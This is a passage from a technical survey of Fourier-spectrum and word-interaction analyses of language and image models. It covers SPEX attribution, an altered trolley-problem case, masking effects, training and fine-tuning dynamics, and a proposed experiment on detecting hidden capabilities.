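Apart from sampling error, these figures are lower limits on the true shares, because the methods estimate their coefficients from a limited number of masks and so fall short of the best approximation. For the shortest reviews, at least 84% of the varying energy is at degree 1 and almost all of it is at degree 3 or below. The questions have much more energy at higher degrees, which makes sense for the ones about several articles, because answering them means combining facts from up to three sentences. In one case with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way term that SPEX found consisted of exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary.

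On the longest reviews, SPEX reached an R² of 0.71 with only 82 coefficients on average, while a degree-1 approximation using every word reached 0.59. The 0.29 that SPEX left unexplained could be at high degrees or spread over many low-degree terms that are too small to find, and R² can't show which.

### Two hundred terms, and their subsets

Running a large model tens of thousands of times for a single prompt takes a lot of compute. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of runs about tenfold. It runs the model on random masks and fits a set of decision trees to the outputs, with each new tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones. A decision tree's Fourier transform is easy to calculate exactly, so the method adds up the transforms of all the trees and keeps the largest coefficients. About 200 coefficients were as accurate as the full set, both for film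 reviews of 256 to 512 words and for images with captions.

The method works because large terms tend to be nested. Butler and colleagues took the terms with the largest coefficients for 20 examples of each task and removed one word at a time from each term. More than 80% of the resulting smaller terms were also among those with the largest coefficients. For instance, if the term for "never", "fails" and "impress" is large, the terms for its three pairs of words usually are too.

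Part of this result comes from the counting method. Removing the word from a one-word term leaves the constant term, which is nearly always large, so one-word terms almost automatically score 100%. A stricter count, which requires every subset of a term to be large, gave rates that fell as the number of terms grew but remained high.

Nesting is also what one would expect if models respond to phrases. Suppose a model's score rises by 1 only when four particular words are all present. In terms of ±1 switches, this is

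(1 + x1)(1 + x2)(1 + x3)(1 + x4)/16.

The product expands into 16 terms, one for each subset of the four words, each with coefficient 1/16. Of the 15 terms that vary, ten have degree 1 or 2 and only one has degree 4. Two-thirds of the varying energy is therefore at degree 2 or below, although the model responds only to the complete phrase. So a high low-degree share under random masks doesn't mean that a model looks at words one or two at a time.

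The decision trees do badly when the large terms aren't nested. Butler and colleagues show this with an artificial function made of ten random five-word terms and no smaller ones. Each term is a parity of five inputs, a kind of function that also tends to be hard for transformers (see the section on logic functions). Real models may rarely compute such functions, but the evidence for nesting comes from DistilBERT and from CLIP, which matches images to captions, and neither is a large model that writes text.

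The same method works with anything that can be switched off. Butler and colleagues applied it to the attention heads, the parts of each layer that move information between tokens, in a Llama model with eight billion weights. The output they analysed was the model's accuracy on history questions. Combinations of heads accounted for a much larger share of the energy in the last three layers than in the first three. They also used the terms to help decide which heads to remove, and the reduced models answered new questions better than models reduced by scoring each head separately.

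### The altered trolley problem

In the classic trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to hit five people, and pulling a lever would divert it. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, a version in which the trolley is heading away from the five people and pulling the lever might strain a muscle. They asked the model whether it is true or false that you should not pull the lever. The sensible answer is "true", since pulling the lever can't help anyone, but the model answered "false" 92.1% of the time.

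They then masked words in the prompt and measured the log-probability of "true" minus that of "false". SHAP, a popular method that gives each word its own score, attributed most of the error to the two appearances of "trolley". SPEX found a negative fourth-order interaction among both appearances of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Together, these four words pushed the model towards the wrong answer more than their separate effects and smaller combinations would predict.

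The same words make the prompt look like the classic trolley problem, where pulling the lever is the usual answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned that problem too rigidly. This illustrates what a higher-degree term can mean, since no single word in the group would be enough to identify the problem. It is still an interpretation of one interaction in one prompt. Replacing "trolley" and "lever" with less familiar words in the same situation would test it directly.

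The smaller Llama model did about as badly, with 11.8% of its answers correct, but for different reasons. SPEX found a strong interaction among the words "you haven't yet", from the remark that you haven't stretched before pulling the lever. Removing the sentence about the strain raised accuracy to 20.8%, even though that sentence gives another reason not to pull the lever. This rise is better evidence than the interaction because it was measured by changing the prompt and checking the answers.

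### The trouble with half-masked text

When each word is masked with probability one half, a 256-word review almost always loses between 100 and 156 words. People don't write text with so many gaps, and the original review is only one of 2^256 versions that count equally towards the spectrum. BERT was trained to fill in missing words, but with only about 15% missing at a time, and most models that generate text were never trained on such gaps. A measured spectrum may therefore mostly describe how a model responds to broken text, much as a Fourier transform over every possible image would mostly describe static.

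If we instead keep each word of the same four-word phrase with probability p, and use components suited to this distribution, the share of energy at degree k is the probability that exactly k of the four words are missing. Degree 1 then holds 27% of the varying energy at p = 0.5 and 85% at p = 0.9, even though the model and its rule are the same. A low-degree share for a language model is therefore meaningless without the masking rate.

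Standard methods weight masks differently. LIME, which fits a score for each word, gives more weight to texts close to the original. SHAP gives more weight to masks that keep almost all of the words or almost none. On the longest reviews, LIME's R² under uniform masks was 0.59 and SHAP's was −17.31, which is far worse than always predicting the average output. This is partly because SHAP's scores are designed to add up to the model's output for the complete text.

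The choice of placeholder for a masked word also matters. SPEX and ProxySPEX mostly use a token that stands for an unknown word. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead replaces the word's embedding with a list of numbers meant to carry no information. That may disturb the model less, but the model still receives a sentence with missing words.

### Has anyone tested it on new distributions?

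None of these papers checks whether models with a higher low-degree share do better on out-of-distribution data. *SPEX* and *ProxySPEX* test whether their approximations match the model on new masks of the same prompt. This doesn't show how well the model generalises, because an approximation can match the model's mistakes perfectly, as it might for the trolley problem.

Theory offers some reason to expect a connection. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) constructs a transformer for yes/no functions whose first layer computes each Fourier component. If the function has only a few components, all of low degree, the transformer doesn't need large weights, and small changes to its weights raise its loss only a little. Many researchers associate both properties with good generalisation. But the construction shows only that such a transformer exists, and the result doesn't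 cover a change in the input distribution.

The nearest experiment on real language models concerns the wording of prompts. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 50 open models the same multiple-choice questions in slightly different formats, such as with "ANSWERS" in place of "Answers". They compared how strongly each combination of words affected the correct answer across formats. These effects changed least for combinations of few words (low-order interactions) and most for combinations of many. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions were more stable, mainly because their low-order interactions were more stable. Rephrasing the instructions gave similar results.

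Even the low-order interactions weren't very stable. Qin and colleagues score the change in each important interaction from 0 (no change) to 2 (a reversal of sign). The most stable of the 50 models averaged 1.27, the score of an interaction that becomes about 4.5 times as strong. Even when the model's answer stayed the same in their examples, 60% to 80% of the important interactions reversed sign, more than doubled or shrank by more than half.

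Qin and colleagues' measure may exaggerate the difference between low and high orders, because it can amplify noise more at high orders. It uses interactions among words instead of Fourier coefficients. The basic formula for an interaction among k words adds and subtracts the model's outputs on all 2^k subsets of those words. If each output has a small independent random error, the typical error in the result is 2 times that of a single output for two words and 32 times for ten. Kang and colleagues chose the Fourier transform partly to avoid this amplification. Qin and colleagues look for a small number of strong interactions, which may reduce the problem but probably doesn't remove it.

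Lou and colleagues compared different models on the same text and found that the interactions two models shared tended to involve fewer words than those found in only one. Among the unshared interactions, those that raised the probability of the next token were largely cancelled out by others that lowered it. This could mean that low-order interactions reflect real regularities in language, while many of the others are accidents of training. But models that learn from similar text can also share mistakes, so checking whether they agree is a poor substitute for measuring their accuracy on new data.

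Among these papers, only the one by Peters and colleagues directly tests accuracy after a shift, and it uses small transformers and artificial functions. In that experiment, described in the section on logic functions, a preference for low sensitivity led transformers trained on noisy strings to fail on clean ones.

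## Language and image models in training: can the spectrum reveal a hidden capability?

The modular-addition networks had learned most of a working method before their answers improved, and researchers could see this because they knew which frequencies to look for. Image generators and language models can also have abilities that ordinary prompts don't reveal. No published study appears to have checked whether the Fourier spectrum of such a model's learned function shows them. The closest evidence comes from studies that steered a model, split its outputs by something other than frequency, or measured its activations.

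### Steering an image generator before it follows prompts

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise step by step, on tiny pictures of circles. Each picture came with numbers for the circle's colour and size. The training data contained 2,048 pictures each of large red, large blue and small red circles. They tested whether the model could draw a small blue circle, which was not in the training data.

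In their definition, a model has the capability to alter a concept, such as colour, if it can start from any class it saw in training and produce the class that differs only in that concept. The definition doesn't say how one has to ask. They tried three ways at successive checkpoints:

- An ordinary prompt gave the colour and size in the same form as in training.
- Overprompting asked for a stronger blue than usual, for example by raising the blue value from 0.6 to 0.7 and lowering red and green from 0.4 to 0.3.
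- A latent intervention added or subtracted the internal component that represents a concept such as blue.

With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs drew small blue circles almost perfectly after about 8,000 steps, and others failed. With either of the other methods, all five runs succeeded from about 6,000 steps. Both methods failed at earlier checkpoints, so pushing the model towards blue wasn't enough by itself.

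To detect the change, Park and colleagues trained a separate classifier to judge the colour and size of each generated image, then plotted accuracy on colour against accuracy on size. At first, a model asked for a small blue circle drew something close to a class it had seen, with the more conspicuous concept right and the other wrong. The plotted path then turned sharply towards the correct combination, at about the step when steering began to work. The loss and accuracy curves didn't show this turn.

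A spectrum could have revealed the hidden capability, but only by restating the classifier's scores. Let x1 be +1 for a request for blue and −1 for red, let x2 be +1 for large and −1 for small, and score the colour of the output from −1 (red) to +1 (blue). Suppose the model gets the colour right for the three combinations it has seen, and produces a colour score of c when asked for a small blue circle. The coefficient of x1x2 is then (1 − c)/4. As c rises from −1 to 1, this coefficient falls from 1/2 to 0, and the share of energy at degrees 0 and 1 rises from 75% to 100%. This is the same set-up as the product with one missing case, except that here the low-degree continuation is correct. But the coefficient depends only on c, and computing it requires asking the model for the missing combination.

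Park and colleagues also trained a model on photographs of celebrities that included no women in hats. Ordinary prompts for women in hats still failed after two million training steps, although latent interventions could produce them from about 500,000 steps. The model's ordinary outputs stayed close to images of women without hats, so a spectrum of those outputs would probably have given little sign of the capability.

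For the circles, they put the part of the finished model that processes the prompt into earlier checkpoints. Ordinary prompts then produced the right image from about the same point in training as steering did. This means the earlier checkpoints could already draw the image but hadn't yet connected it to the prompt. Most of this evidence comes from simple synthetic pictures, as they acknowledge, and it's uncertain how far it applies to large models.

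### Two phases of learning

Another line of work comes closer to a spectrum. It splits a model's output into interactions among words or image patches, which the previous section introduced. If v is the model's output, the AND interaction between "never" and "fails" is

v(both present) − v(only "never") − v(only "fails") + v(neither).

The interaction between two words is the extra effect of having both, beyond their separate effects. For a larger group, the formula goes through every subset of the group, adding the model's output for that subset if an even number of the group's words is missing and subtracting it if an odd number is. The interaction's order is the number of words in the group. An OR interaction has its effect when at least one of the words is present.

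*Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that interactions change in two phases during training. Before training, most of their strength is at medium orders. In the first phase, the medium and high orders fade, leaving mainly low ones. In the second phase, the network gradually adds interactions of increasing order. The gap between training loss and test loss stays small through the first phase and widens soon after the second begins.

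The starting pattern is what random outputs would give. If the outputs were independent random numbers, the total strength would peak at order 6, because ten words form 252 groups of five but only ten groups of one, and the formula also amplifies noise more for larger groups.

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, found the same phases in image networks, a network for 3D shapes and two small BERT models that rated film reviews. They explain the second phase by treating training as a regression with noise that gradually shrinks. Noise most affects interactions among large groups of inputs, so the best fit suppresses these high-order interactions while the noise is large and restores them as the noise shrinks.

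The predicted distributions matched the measured ones well, but the test was easier than it sounds because the predictions used the final interactions from the trained network and the noise level that gave the best match at each stage. The theory also assumes that the noise shrinks, instead of deriving this from gradient descent.

High-order interactions can come from useful learning as well as overfitting. Zhang and colleagues note that test accuracy keeps rising in the second phase, because the network learns useful and overfitted patterns together. A new ability that depends on combining many words would also add high-order interactions. The 2025 paper *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* looks at how interaction strength is distributed across all orders. It finds that by the end of the useful phase, strength falls steadily with order, while the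 noise from the random starting weights is concentrated at middle orders.

### An interaction's order is not its Fourier degree

Order and degree both count words, but a high-order interaction can have most of its energy at low degrees. An AND of d words is 1 when all the words are present and 0 otherwise. It expands into 2^d products with equal coefficients, one for each subset of the words, like the four-word phrase in the previous section. Only one product contains all d words, so 1 part in 2^d of the energy is at degree d. For a ten-word AND, less than 0.1% of the energy is at degree 10, and 62% is at degree 5 or below.

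Conversely, the parity of three words has all its energy at degree 3 but consists of AND interactions of every order: 8 for the group of three, −4 for each pair and 2 for each single word. The highest order and the highest degree are always equal because both come from the same polynomial, but the strength can be spread quite differently across the lower orders and degrees.

If all the interactions are known and written as ANDs, they are easy to convert to Fourier coefficients. The coefficient of a product is the sum of I(T)/2^|T| over every group T that contains all of the product's words, where I(T) is the interaction's strength and |T| is its order. Dividing by 2^|T| makes large groups hard to see in a spectrum. If each word is present half the time, a ten-word AND of strength 1 contributes about 1/256 as much variance as a single word of the same strength. High-order interactions could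 therefore grow obviously on Ren and colleagues' graphs while barely changing the Fourier energy.

### Fine-tuning language models

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, tracked interactions during supervised fine-tuning, in which a trained model learns from further examples of prompts and good answers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models with three to eight billion weights on data covering emotions in short texts, legal questions and general instructions. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

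They sorted interactions into those that fine-tuning removed, preserved or added, and applied three measures:

- Order is the number of words in the interaction.
- Generalisability is the proportion of total strength in interactions that a different language model also has, with the same sign.
- The uncancelled ratio is the size of the sum of the effects, divided by the sum of their sizes. For effects of 3, −2, 1 and −1, it is 1/7, or 14%.

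Most removals happened within about 1,000 steps. The removed interactions were mostly high-order, almost none appeared in the other model, and their effects nearly cancelled out. The preserved ones were mostly low-order, and usually more than half of their strength was shared. Further training added many high-order interactions that resembled the removed ones. Zhang and colleagues report that the appearance of these interactions correlated strongly with a growing gap between training and test loss, and they suggest using interactions to decide when to stop fine-tuning.

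This is good evidence that the interactions change in a regular way, but the measures don't show that the removed ones are noise, because effects that cancel when every word is present may not cancel when one is missing. The study also looks only at outputs, and an interaction could vanish from those without the model losing the underlying ability. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites evidence that fine-tuning can mask abilities of the original model in ways that simple changes reverse.

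*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of high-order interactions, those among many words, more directly. It compares six methods of distillation, in which a small student model learns from a larger teacher, on GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA models. All six pushed most interactions close to zero, especially the high-order ones. Fine-tuning without a teacher did this less, which makes it less clear how general the clean-up found by Zhang and colleagues is.

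Wang and colleagues then added a penalty on complex interactions during distillation. Scores improved on both the original kind of data and out-of-distribution benchmarks. This is evidence that fewer complex interactions can help out-of-distribution generalisation, and it is better evidence than a correlation because they changed the interactions deliberately. It is still only weak evidence about the low-frequency share, since they penalised the order of interactions rather than degree.

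### The shape of the activations

A rival approach measures the model's internal activations. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) ran text through checkpoints of OLMo and Pythia, two families of language models whose developers published copies saved throughout training. They recorded the activations for the last token of each text and measured how many directions these activations varied in. Their main measure, RankMe, converts the same kind of entropy that fell before grokking into an effective number of directions.

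RankMe fell sharply early in training, rose two- to threefold, and then fell again. During the rise, the models' predictions increasingly matched the frequencies of short word sequences in their training data. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, improved mostly during the second fall. Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational.

RankMe measures activations, so it can change even when the learned function doesn't. Stretching the last layer's activations in one direction and shrinking the corresponding weights by the same factor changes RankMe but leaves every output the same. The directions with the most variance also aren't necessarily the most useful. Keeping only the top ten reduced Pythia-1B's accuracy on a set of science questions from 84% to 23%, while removing those ten gave 85%.

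In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) asked whether such changes come before new abilities. In small transformers trained on eight tasks, the collapse in RankMe always came before the model learned addition, multiplication or modular arithmetic. In a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights, the collapse and recovery came about 49,000 steps before the model began to solve a logical deduction task.

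The recovery was over by step 1,000. A change that happens at the start of every run will come before anything the model learns later, so the long gap does not by itself make it a warning. The same collapse occurred in a Pythia model with 410 million weights, where it would have been a false alarm, because that model reached only 28% on the task and then fell to 4%.

Billa also trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read the answers from the model's activations. The probes often succeeded before the model could give the answers itself. This is closer to detecting a hidden capability, but the probes learn from correct answers too. When the task was to compare two numbers, probes scored well even when the model's weights were random.

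Signals tied to a known mechanism are more specific, but someone has to work out the mechanism first, as with the waves in modular addition. To continue a repeated sequence, a transformer can use one attention head that looks at the previous token and another that finds the earlier occurrence. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) found that the previous-token head forms before the copying ability in Pythia and in two generations of OLMo. In OLMo-2, the head was present after one billion tokens of training, and the ability first appeared at the 21-billion-token checkpoint.

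### A rare ability barely changes the spectrum

Rare behaviour has little effect on a spectrum, as the first section explained, even when it is fully visible in the outputs. Suppose a model with ten yes/no inputs always outputs −1, then learns to output +1 when all ten are on and −1 otherwise. Its function is now −1 plus twice the AND of the inputs, so the constant term changes from −1 to −1 + 2/1,024, and its energy drops from 1 to about 0.996. The low-frequency share at a cutoff of 5 falls from 100% to 99.85%.

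Leaving out the constant term helps in this example because the model's output had no other variation. A real model's output varies for many reasons, and the 0.4% would be too small to distinguish from the other variation. A researcher who ran 3,000 random inputs would encounter the trigger about three times.

The solution is to choose inputs on which the trigger is common. The table uses Fourier components suited to each distribution, and the function is the same in every row:

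| Chance that each input is on | Chance of the trigger | Energy that leaves the constant term | Varying energy at degree 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1% |
| 80% | 11% | 38% | 30% |
| 90% | 35% | 91% | 59% |

To reveal a language model's hidden capability, the measurement has to start from a prompt that contains the trigger and mask only a few words. Masking can't add words, so no masked copy will contain the trigger unless the original prompt does.

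Averages hide local changes in ordinary training too. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens in models with up to six billion weights. A typical token's loss stayed flat, dropped over a short interval and then levelled off, while the average over all tokens fell smoothly.

### How to test the spectrum directly

The available work does not directly test whether the spectrum can reveal a hidden capability. Haris and colleagues cite a study that used average sensitivity to track grokking. *Spectral Lens* (2026) studies the spectra of language models' activations and gradients, but its Fourier components come from a toy model.

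A spectrum should reveal a hidden capability in at least one situation. Suppose a model answers yes/no questions, and its score for "yes" is −5 plus the correct answer, coded as +1 or −1. The score is always negative, so the model always answers "no" and does no better than chance if half the correct answers are "yes". The constant term holds about 96% of the energy, but removing it leaves a spectrum identical to the target's. A simpler check would also find this capability, because the score is always higher when the correct answer is "yes", so the spectrum is only worth computing if it does better than that check.

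An experiment could go as follows:

1. Write question templates with ten places where a word or number can take either of two values, so that all 1,024 versions are valid questions. Running every version gives the exact spectrum without masking. Fifty templates and 20 checkpoints would take about a million runs.
2. Choose checkpoints with equal ordinary accuracy but different potential. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found two OLMo checkpoints that both scored 3.5% on arithmetic problems. After the same further training with rewards for correct answers, their best runs reached 8.5% and 55%.
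3. Use several methods to establish which checkpoints have the ability. Training on correct answers may teach it, so Mao and colleagues also gave rewards at random, which carry no information about correctness. One checkpoint started at 13.5%, and four of its eight runs rose to between 59% and 77.5%. But the average change at other checkpoints from the same late stage of training was sometimes negative. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, proposes soft prompts, which are lists of numbers that gradient descent adjusts to bring out an ability. Nordby also warns that failing to bring out an ability doesn't prove that it is absent.
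4. Measure the low-frequency share without the constant term, and separately how well the coefficients match the target's. Compare both with simpler predictors: the difference in score between right and wrong answers, linear probes and RankMe. Choose cutoffs on some tasks and test them on others, with unrelated templates to check for false alarms.
5. Repeat the test with several random starts. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that abilities appear at random times in Pythia models, and used ten starts for each of five sizes.

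The low-frequency share would pass the test if it separated checkpoints with equal accuracy but different potential, and did so better than the simpler predictors. If only the match with the target's coefficients passed, researchers could use the method to confirm an ability they already suspected, but not to discover others.
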